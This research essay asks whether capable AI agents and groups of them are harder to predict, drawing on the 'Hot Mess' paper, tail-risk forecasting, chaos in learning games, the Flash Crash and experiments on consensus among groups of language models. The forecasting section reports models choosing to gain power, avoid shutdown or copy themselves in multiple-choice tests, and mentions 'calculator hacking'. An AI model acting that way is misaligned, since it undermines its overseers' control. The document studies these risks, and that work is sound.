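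The results on model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the share of their error due to variance fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the increase noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a simple procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger of these models got closer to that point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

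Hägele and colleagues report that failures become more incoherent and less systematic as tasks get harder. They suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper's results do not support its conclusion. It points out that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Its main objection is to the measure of incoherence. A superhuman system that almost never erred could score as highly "incoherent" if its few errors were scattered, even if it pursued a goal very effectively. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. The essay adds that the small models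 in the imitation experiment failed because they lacked ability, which is little evidence about a capable system that wants something else. A reply on behalf of the paper's authors accepted some of the criticism, including that parts of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. It said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for the measure.

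The objection to the measure also matters for premise 1, because the share of error due to variance can rise while a model becomes more predictable. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, and a new model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 6. The new model's answers scatter much less, yet the share of error due to variance has tripled, from 20% to 60%. The variance itself is more relevant to prediction, and in the imitation experiment it fell as the models grew, though more slowly than the bias.

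Averaging can also reduce scatter. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, up to the 32 they tried. An agent cannot average its attempts this way once it has sent an email or deleted a file. Averaging does not reduce bias. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate where developers have rewarded the wrong thing, because a more capable model would then pursue the wrong target more reliably. Such a model would be easy to predict once people knew its target, but more dangerous than a scattered one.

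### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model's typical answers may become more consistent while its rare, harmful acts stay hard to foresee. Methods for estimating how often such acts occur have improved quickly. The method by Jones and colleagues, which extrapolates from the riskiest requests in a small test, also works to some extent for misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. From samples of up to 1,000 sets, they forecast the highest probability of a bad choice among up to 90,000. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice the more likely one. A model may also act differently in real work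 than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers deliberately make an unsafe version of the model. This version often gives harmful answers, so researchers can collect them from few samples and then weight each one by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts for a thousandth. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

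Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors in OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT conversations, including the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, to differences between the simulation and the real service rather than to the model. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

A faithful simulation is harder to build for agents, because one run can involve hundreds of steps that depend on files, websites and other programs. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the responses that an agent's tools would return in coding tasks. An AI judge, asked which of two runs was real, at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the second model the original run, the code and records of past responses, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected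 from guessing.

These teams were testing forecasting methods, and none set out to learn whether the same method does worse on a stronger model. Eshra and colleagues come closest to a comparison. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found severe behaviour such as extremely long answers in every one, at rates that varied widely. But a model that behaves badly more often isn't necessarily less predictable.

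### The record of public forecasts

People have also forecast the progress of AI as a whole. In a survey that began in late 2024, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

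| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

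The forecasts for research tasks and mathematics were almost exact, but progress in cybersecurity was much faster than expected. Revenue was nearly double the forecast. The starting figure was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would still have led to a forecast of only about $19 billion. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did. These forecasters were therefore better at predicting test scores than their real-world consequences, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to prepare for harm.

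Other forecasting records are mixed too. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks the length of coding tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that this length grew 1.04 times as fast as one of the project's forecasts predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph it originally published, which contained an error. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of notable public claims, found that most of them overestimated progress, though it notes that people who make bold short-term predictions tend to expect a lot of progress.

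State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) graded its ten forecasts from the year before, which ran into 2026, as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. If partial hits count as half, that is a score of 45%, compared with 59% for its forecasts from 2018 to 2024. Ten forecasts are too few to show that AI has become harder to predict, and the questions change every year. The follow-up survey, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, cannot be fully scored until the year is over.

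### What greater capability changes

As a model becomes more capable, its outcome on any one task first becomes harder to predict and then easier. In the table of steps above, a model with an accuracy of 0.8 per step will almost certainly fail the 20-step task. At 0.98, it succeeds two times in three, so a forecast for a single run is often wrong. At 0.999, it will almost certainly succeed. Premise 1 is therefore true of outcomes only during the first part of a model's improvement.

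But people give better agents longer and harder tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time, so an employer who gives a better agent longer work is again unsure whether it will succeed. Longer work also makes the agent's individual steps harder to predict, if the findings on reasoning length carry over. On easy questions, the larger models' errors were more consistent. On this evidence, prediction gets worse mainly because the tasks get longer and harder.

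Researchers have become better at predicting how often each behaviour occurs (distributional prediction) because their methods have improved. None of these studies measured whether those predictions would get worse as systems became more capable if the methods stayed the same. They also didn't measure act prediction in the form that premise 1 needs. Researchers could do that by having people forecast the next steps of a weak agent and a strong one on the same tasks, then comparing how often the forecasts are right.

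## How interaction can make predictable systems hard to forecast

Premise 2 is that interaction makes a group of systems harder to predict than its members. Mathematicians and economists have studied this possibility for decades, using learners much simpler than today's AI agents.

### Two kinds of emergence

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a system's state weakly emergent if it follows from the system's parts, their rules and the outside conditions, but can be derived from them only by simulation. Forecasting such a state requires working through the system's steps one at a time, so a forecast twice as far ahead takes about twice as much work.

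Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. These rules are simple, but a pattern of five living cells called the "R pentomino" grows into a large, scattered pattern, and the only way Bedau knows to tell whether it will grow forever is to run it. Conway also proved that patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation. Turing's result on the halting problem therefore applies to the game, so there can be no general shortcut for telling whether a pattern will grow forever.

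In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about its parts. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau finds the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no sign that science needs it.

Premise 2 needs only weak emergence. As with a single system, someone who had the agents' code, inputs and random numbers could in principle replay what the group did. The premise requires only that people can't work out what the group will do with less computation than running it takes, or can't work it out in time. Evidence of weak emergence is therefore relevant to the argument, but it gives no reason to think that the behavior of groups of agents can't be explained.

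Weak emergence also doesn't rule out simple regularities. Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that Bedau's definition is incomplete because an emergent state must also be compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a list of what every part is doing. For example, a driver can describe a traffic jam by its length and speed without knowing anything about the individual cars.

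### Chaos in a children's game

Simulating a chaotic system is unreliable even if its rules are exact and involve no chance, because small errors in the starting point grow. Bedau treats chaos as one of several sources of weak emergence.

Chaos can arise between just two learners. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players of rock-paper-scissors who gradually play a move more often if it has been doing better than their average. These learners do not settle into the game's Nash equilibrium, in which both play each move a third of the time and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If a tie is worth nothing, their strategies circle regularly. Sato and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that one player gains from a tie and the other loses the same amount. With ties worth a quarter of a win, three of the five starting points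 they list led to chaos, and with ties worth half a win, four did.

They measured the chaos with the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two nearby paths separate. The largest value they report is 0.0616 per unit of time, so a small gap doubles about every 11 units. Measuring the players' starting strategies a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about ten doublings, or 112 units. Regular and chaotic starting points are also so finely mixed that nobody can tell in advance whether a given one will lead to chaos.

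Sato and colleagues suggest that more skilled players may not avoid this either. If one player's learning follows a regular pattern, an opponent who notices can exploit it, so such patterns tend not to last between good players. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the Nash equilibrium or in chaos. If they are right, this would give premise 2 some support for highly capable agents. But at the equilibrium, the next move is random with exactly known probabilities, so distributional prediction would be easy.

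### Two roads

An example with commuters shows how a group can become unpredictable while its members keep following the same simple rule. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, consider a large population that chooses each day between two roads. The more drivers use a road, the slower it is. Let x be the share of drivers on the first road and b the share at which both roads take equally long. It will not matter which driver is which, because all of them use the same standard learning rule, which makes a driver less likely to choose a road the slower it was the day before. The next day's share is

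x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))).

If x is above b, the first road is overcrowded, so the exponential is greater than 1 and its share falls. The number a measures how strongly the group reacts. It rises if each driver reacts more sharply to delays or if there are more drivers, since more drivers make the crowded road slower.

The drivers are at equilibrium when x = b. If the share is off by a small amount d, it will be off by about (1 − ab(1 − b))d the next day. The error shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires a to be below 2/(b(1 − b)). For b = 0.7, where the first road is the wider one, this limit is about 9.5. At a = 8 the multiplier is −0.68, so the drivers overshoot by less each day. At a = 16 it is −2.36, so a small error more than doubles each day as the drivers overshoot.

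The table follows two populations, one starting with 20.0% of drivers on the first road and the other with 20.1%.

| Day | a = 8, from 20.0% | a = 8, from 20.1% | a = 16, from 20.0% | a = 16, from 20.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.2% | 93.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 68.1% | 68.1% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 71.3% | 71.3% | 31.8% | 32.0% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| 8 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 98.1% | 98.4% |
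| 11 | 70.1% | 70.1% | 54.2% | 44.5% |
| 13 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| 16 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 47.1% | 91.6% |
| 17 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 97.2% | 25.6% |
| 18 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 30.9% | 99.8% |

At a = 8, both populations settle at 70% and the small difference disappears. At a = 16, the forecast is good for about a week, poor by day 11 and useless by day 16. Doubling the number of drivers raises a from 8 to 16, even if drivers react to delays as before. A single driver among commuters with fixed habits would simply drift towards the faster road.

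Chotibut and colleagues prove that whenever b is not exactly one half, a large enough a makes the system chaotic. We can check this at a = 16 using one of their theorems, which guarantees chaos for a rule of this kind if it has a cycle whose length is not a power of two. A population that starts at 93.7% is higher five days later, at 97.2%, while one that starts at 99.2% is lower, at 79.0%. Some starting point in between must therefore return exactly to itself after five days, and five is not a power of two.

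Chaos in this mathematical sense means that there are infinitely many starting points whose paths repeatedly come close together and separate again. These starting points can be rare, so a proof of chaos does not show that most populations are hard to forecast in practice. At a = 20, for example, the rule is also provably chaotic, yet a population that starts at 20% soon settles into a three-day cycle of about 13%, 100% and 97%, which is easy to forecast.

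### Why the average stays put

Although the daily share at a = 16 is erratic, its long-run average is exactly the equilibrium share b. The proof, which Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2018) gave in *Family of chaotic maps from game theory*, is short. Let L = ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds that a driver takes the first road. The rule then becomes

L′ = L − a(x − b).

Each day, L changes by −a times that day's deviation from equilibrium, so after n days it has changed by −a times the sum of the deviations. L stays within a limited range because drivers always leave a very crowded road. At a = 16, that range is about −1.4 to 7.5 for the populations in the table. The deviations therefore never add up to more than about 0.6, and the average over n days is within about 0.6/n of b. After 1,000 days, the average is within about 0.06 percentage points of 70%. Over the first 20 days,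 the two erratic populations already average 69.3% and 69.6%.

A city could rely on this forecast if it only needed to know how much wear each road would get, but the average does not show how bad the traffic is. Total travel time exceeds its equilibrium level by the average squared deviation divided by b(1 − b). For the population that started at 20.0%, this excess is 41% over the first 20 days, even though the average share is the same as in the calm case.

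Traffic can be even worse when it is predictable. Chotibut and colleagues show that if the two roads are identical (b = 0.5), chaos never occurs, but the population falls into a two-day cycle once a exceeds 8. When a is very large, nearly everyone takes one road one day and the other road the next, and total travel time approaches twice its best value. Everyone could foresee these jams, but the drivers' learning rule would still produce them.

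### More players and more choices

Real groups are more varied than a population of identical drivers. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) let drivers differ in their starting habits and in how fast they learn. If all of them learn slowly enough, the population settles. If the roads differ and all of them learn fast enough, the population becomes chaotic, so diversity alone does not prevent chaos. In one example with 999 types of driver, the average cost of each road still converged quickly. The time average over the whole population always converges to b, but the time average for one type of driver can converge to a different value. A forecast that is right for the population may therefore be wrong for a group within it.

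Chaos also arises under other learning rules. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) proves that it occurs in some populations whose members switch strategy by comparing how well the alternatives do.

Forecasting can also become harder when players have more possible moves. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) randomly generated two-player games with 50 moves for each player and had both players learn from experience. Some pairs settled on fixed strategies, and others repeated a cycle of strategies. But over a large range of conditions, the strategies never settled into either pattern, and a player could be almost certain to choose a move for a short time and then almost never choose it.

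This chaos was so hard to forecast because it had a high dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the strategies varied. When the dimension is low, an observer can search the past for a similar situation and see what happened next. But in high-dimensional chaos, similar situations almost never recur, and Galla and Farmer argue that no reasonable amount of data would be enough. An observer without access to the players' rules would then do little better than if the players were choosing at random. Galla and Farmer found stable learning mostly when one player's gain was close to the other's loss and both players quickly forgot the past, while long memories and unrelated payoffs tended to produce chaos.

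Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended this work in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. They found that the range of conditions under which learning settles on a single stable outcome shrinks to nothing as the number of players goes to infinity. This is the most direct theoretical support for premise 2, because it concerns what happens as a group grows. According to their 2016 preprint, when learning does not settle on a single outcome, competitive games tend to produce cycles or chaos, while cooperative games tend to have many stable outcomes. It may be hard to predict which outcome the players of a cooperative game will reach, but they stay there once they reach it.

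These results concern games with random payoffs, but people rarely build markets or teams at random. An employer who gives 1,000 agents one goal and a shared task list has created a highly structured game. The finding about large groups is a reason to test such a team as a whole, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the team is to become chaotic.

### Ways to calm a group

Groups that become unstable by reacting too strongly can be made to react less, but this may work slowly, or fail if the group keeps growing. In the routing game, a standard theorem guarantees that if drivers respond less and less strongly over time, their average travel time approaches what it would have been if they had always taken the better road. But Chotibut and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee this will happen soon. The wait grows with the population, and they suggest it could be hundreds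 of years for New York City's drivers. If reactions shrink in proportion to 1/√n after n days, new arrivals can cancel the effect, since a population that grows like √n is enough to keep a above the chaotic threshold forever.

Slow convergence also appears in more practical settings. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations of 20 mobile devices choosing among three wireless networks. In these simulations, learning rules of this family failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy rules.

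Forgetting may prevent chaos more effectively. *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* finds that when drivers in the two-road game discount the past heavily enough, traffic settles into a two-day cycle instead of becoming chaotic. This fits Galla and Farmer's finding that short memories favour stability. The cycle can still involve traffic jams, even though it is predictable.

### The Flash Crash

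On 6 May 2010, simple trading programs produced a feedback loop in a real US market. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises the staff findings that the US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published that September. According to these findings, the loop involved a program selling E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

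This rule seems cautious because high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. At first, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought what the program sold. When they began to resell those contracts, volume rose, so the program sold faster. Soon they were passing contracts back and forth among themselves because too few other buyers remained. If this had doubled the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, the program would have raised its sales from 900 a minute to 1,800, even though no new buyers had appeared.

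FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where the contracts traded, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The program kept following the same rule and sold until 2:51, but it was now selling into a rising market because other traders had changed their behavior.

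CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and led to the recovery. CME has an interest in saying so, but the timing fits, and FIA, a futures industry association, reports CFTC staff findings that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal afterwards. The safeguard did not require anyone to forecast the crash or understand its cause. However, it did not protect the market for individual shares, where a second shortage of buyers began at about the same time as the pause.

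The crash shows that people can know a program's rule exactly and still fail to foresee what it will do in a market, because the rule's input depends on how other programs respond. The official account describes a feedback loop, but a feedback loop is not itself evidence of chaos. No one showed that a tiny change in the morning's prices would have prevented the crash, and other very large sales have passed without one.

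### What chaos leaves predictable

Chaos limits how far ahead we can forecast the path a group will take, but some statistics about the group, such as the average share of drivers in the two-road game, can be forecast further ahead. In the terms used earlier, act prediction can fail after a few days while distributional prediction remains accurate for years.

This regularity is not guaranteed. Chotibut and colleagues cite a game with three moves for each player in which the same learning rule does not converge even on average. In some versions of the two-road game with b = 0.61, the population can end up in either of two cycles, depending on where it starts. The cycles have the same average share but different travel times. Someone who observed only one population might therefore estimate the delay from congestion very precisely and still be wrong about the delay in the next population.

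Interaction can also make a group easier to predict than its members. At a = 8, a population with any of a wide range of habits ends up at 70%, so a forecaster does not need to know its starting point. Pricing programs may likewise settle on a steady high price, which would be easy to forecast but bad for customers. Premise 2 is false as a general rule, though it holds for some groups. In these models, the risk is greatest when many members react strongly to one another and remember a long history.

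Finding out whether AI agents form such groups requires measurement. The learners in these models see a few numbers and adjust a few probabilities. An agent built on a language model can read a message from another agent, guess why the first road is empty, and propose a rota. Any of these might steady the traffic or send all the agents onto the wrong road at once. Experiments with groups of language models have begun to test which happens.

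## Predicting groups of language models from measurements of one

Researchers can give a language model the same text 200 times, with no record of earlier exchanges, and it will answer with the same probabilities each time. Social scientists cannot repeat a situation this way with a person, who would remember the earlier trials, so they can rarely measure how the members of a crowd respond to one another. With language models, researchers can therefore test premise 2, that interaction makes a group harder to predict than its members, by trying to forecast a group's behavior from measurements of one of its agents.

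They start by querying one agent many times, varying the information about the other agents in the query, and count how often it gives each answer. This gives the agent's response function, the probability that it takes each action given what it sees others do. They feed the response function into mean-field theory, which predicts the behavior of a large group by assuming that each member responds to the average state of the others. Finally, they run the whole group, with a language model making every decision, and compare the result with the prediction.

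### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied a very simple case. Each agent received a list of all the other agents and their opinions, then chose its own. The opinions were the letters k and z, so there was no reason to prefer either. The agents had no memory and updated their opinions one at a time.

Let m be the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z. If 60 of 100 agents support k, m is 0.2. For nearly every model tested, the probability that an agent chose k was close to

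P(m) = ½(1 + tanh(βm)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. At β = 0 it picks at random, and at a very large β it always joins the larger side.

If every agent chooses k with probability P, the new value of m will on average be P − (1 − P), which equals tanh(βm). The group therefore stays where it is only when

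m = tanh(βm).

The table applies this to a group that starts with a 60–40 split, assuming for simplicity that all the agents choose again at the same time in each round.

| Round | m if β = 0.9 | m if β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

At β = 0.9 the majority shrinks toward zero and the group never reaches a consensus. At β = 1.2 the majority grows until m is about 0.66, a split of 83% to 17%. The tipping point is at β = 1 because tanh(βm) is close to βm when m is small, so each round multiplies a small majority by about β.

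Unanimity requires a stronger majority force, roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while agents running the weaker Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, the majority force also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that unprompted agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Among these models, which are now old, the more capable ones could coordinate in larger groups.

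When such a group is evenly split, an agent's next choice is as hard to predict as a coin toss, but someone who has measured β can predict whether the group will come to agree. They cannot predict which letter it will agree on, because the equation is symmetric and has both 0.66 and −0.66 as solutions. In practice, a slight preference for one option can break the tie. When De Marzo and colleagues named the opinions "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted.

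### Preferences that appear only in company

A group can also prefer an option that its agents don't prefer when tested alone. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had agents play a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each name a letter at the same time, and both gain 100 points if the letters match or lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. Its instructions don't mention a larger group or ask for group-wide agreement.

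Groups of 24 agents nevertheless settled on one of ten letters, and for three of the four models they did so within about 15 rounds. This is emergent behaviour in the sense that applies to groups. Some letters won much more often than others, even for models whose agents had no detectable preference on their first move.

Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After a match it almost always repeated the winning letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. But after two mismatches it favored M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent that had played the letters in the reverse order chose Q next only 45% of the time. By the third interaction M's share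 had risen to about 56%, and from then on each match on M made further matches on M more likely.

A safety test of an agent with an empty memory would have missed this bias, but testing the same agent with two remembered mismatches would have found it without running a group. The result therefore supports the claim that ordinary tests of single agents are not enough, but it does not show that single-agent measurements cannot predict the group's behaviour.

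Ashery and colleagues also tested how many stubborn agents, which always name the other letter, it takes to overturn a settled convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group (one agent among 48) for one model and letter to 67% for another. Llama 3.1 groups that started with agreement on Q switched to M without any stubborn agents. A tipping point measured for one model could therefore be badly wrong for another.

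### Larger groups, more certain outcomes

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of testing into a forecasting method. In a naming game with two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. For each state, they read off the model's probability of producing each word. They could then simulate very large groups without calling the model again, and they checked these simulations against groups of real language-model agents.

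For the largest groups they used mean-field theory. Let xₖ be the share of agents in memory state k. It changes according to

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j).

The first term accounts for agents leaving state k, since an agent's memory changes when it plays. The second term adds up all the ways of entering state k. An agent in state i meets one in state j with frequency xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the first agent is in state k after the meeting.

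Across four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded, interaction between agents sometimes amplified a preference that single agents already had and sometimes created one where they had none. It could also reverse a preference, as when Llama agents that favoured "straight" over "gay" on their own tended to settle on "gay" in groups of six or more. With the pair "her" and "his", agents from all four models had nearly identical tendencies when alone, but groups converged on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two.

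These results look like good evidence for premise 2, but the effect of group size is evidence against it. The table shows how often GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African".

| Number of agents | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a group of three, a couple of chance matches early on can make either word win. In a group of 1,000, such accidents largely cancel out, leaving the small, systematic bias in how the agents respond to their memories. This makes the outcome practically certain, even though each agent is as random as before.

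The group size at which this happens ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large Llama groups did not reach a consensus on two of the pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more". The theory accounts for this too. For "less"/"more", for example, both kinds of consensus are unstable, so a group that comes close to either one moves away again.

In these games any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama groups could agree on "young" or "old" after all when each agent had a fixed set of neighbours. They could do so only on networks where agents had similar numbers of neighbours, and they no longer agreed when the researchers kept reshuffling who the neighbours were. A correct forecast for the fully mixed group would have been wrong for the same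 agents on a fixed network of this kind.

### How a post spreads

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked what researchers have to measure in one agent to predict how a network of 1,000 behaves. The agents all ran the small open model Mistral 7B and acted as social media users who wanted to maximise engagement. Each agent saw a post, was told how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and answered YES or NO to sharing it. A few randomly chosen agents shared the post at the start. An agent then decided again whenever more of its contacts had shared the post, until no new agents did. Two of the four posts were about limiting or stopping migration, one was about defunding the police and one was about the right to own a gun.

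The response function here, f(m, k), is the chance that an agent with k contacts, m of which have already shared the post, answers YES when asked once. Baumann and Starnini estimated it with 200 queries for each combination of m and k, for agents with up to 155 contacts.

Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the fraction and the number of its contacts who had already shared it. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Many theories of how behaviour spreads assume that agents would act alike in these two cases, because the fraction is 20% in both. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 28% to 34% of them had shared, compared with 8% to 12% for an agent with 152 contacts.

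Agents with many contacts also get more chances. If an agent's contacts share one after another, it decides once at each count, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of sharing after one contact has shared, 20% after two and 40% after three. The chance that it declines all three times is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.43, so it has a 57% chance of sharing overall, although its chance was never above 40% at any single decision.

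To get from F to the whole network, Baumann and Starnini solve an equation for q, the chance that a contact has shared:

q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σₖ qₖA(k, q).

Here ρ₀ is the share of agents that start the cascade, and qₖ is the chance that a contact itself has k contacts. A(k, q) is the chance that such a contact shares, calculated from F by assuming that each of its other contacts has shared with probability q. The calculation starts with q = 0, evaluates the right-hand side, uses the result as the new q and repeats until q stops changing. The final q gives the predicted size of the cascade.

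They compared these predictions with full simulations on three kinds of network, one sparse, one denser and one with a few highly connected hubs. The predictions closely matched how far each post spread and how many initial sharers it took to set off widespread sharing. On the sparse network, for example, the gun post suddenly reached 73% of agents once the initial sharers made up about 1.6%, while the spread of the other posts grew only gradually. This happened because, in the single-agent measurements, an agent with three contacts, one of which had shared, passed on the gun post with probability 0.82 and each of the others with probability 0.23 at most.

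### What happens when the measurement leaves something out

Baumann and Starnini also made forecasts that ignored how many contacts an agent has. One version averaged the measured responses over all the numbers of contacts that occurred in the network, so only the fraction mattered. In this forecast, every post on the network with hubs spread from almost no initial sharers, when in fact several percent of the agents had to share it first. Agents with ten or more contacts share most readily, and they made up 11% of that network but 94% of the average. On the sparse network, the same averaging had the opposite effect on the gun post, and the forecast missed its large cascade.

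Their other shortcut was to measure the response in one large group, as De Marzo and colleagues did, and apply it to every member of the network. When they assumed the response depended on the fraction of contacts, they predicted that every network would tip at the smallest number of initial sharers. When they assumed it depended on the number of contacts, they predicted that the posts would hardly spread. No standard correction would fix these forecasts, because the size of the error, and sometimes its direction, depended on the post.

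The success of the full measurement is not very surprising. Each decision depended only on the post, m and k, and the researchers had measured the response to all three, so a correct theory was bound to come close. The forecast's poor performance without k is more informative, because earlier work had ignored that variable.

The full measurement also took about two million queries per post. A single cascade on the network with hubs involves at most about 6,000 decisions, so the researchers could have used the same number of queries to run more than 300 cascades and observe the results directly. Measuring is worthwhile if they want to forecast many networks, since the same response function works for any network whose agents have between 1 and 155 contacts.

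Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, proposes that a simple model of one average agent can stand in for a whole group if all agents react to the same signal, such as the national inflation rate. The model's error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a group 100 times as large gives a tenth of the error. If agents react only to their neighbours, adding more agents does not remove the error, because an average agent has no particular neighbours. This fits what Baumann and Starnini found. Designers therefore have some influence over predictability, since they decide whether agents see a shared feed or a local one.

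### A forecast that failed

In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) committed to a forecast about groups of language models before running them, which is the hardest test of such a forecast. Fukushima wanted to know when discussion would lead a group to the wrong answer. In the experiment, groups of 32 agents running Llama 3.1 8B debated whether claims about the climate were true. In each of eight rounds, every agent read short messages from some of the others, gave its own verdict and wrote a new message.

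From 31,824 single-agent queries, Fukushima found that the agent's verdict followed a simple sum. The claim gives the agent a starting score, each message for the correct side adds to it, and each message for the wrong side subtracts from it. A score of zero means even odds of a correct verdict. The more messages the agent reads, the less each one counts. Fukushima then used mean-field theory to predict that a wrong consensus would become impossible, however few agents were right at the start, if agents read on average fewer than 6.4 of the 31 messages available.

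Fukushima saved this prediction in a time-stamped file before running any groups, though not with an outside registry. The prediction failed when tested over 1,414 runs. The correct side won less than half the time from every starting point. Even when 24 of the 32 agents began with the right answer, the group reached it in only 28% to 45% of runs. Reading fewer messages helped a little. Among groups that began with few correct agents, it lowered the rate of wrong consensus from 98% to 75%, but the prediction required a rate below 20%.

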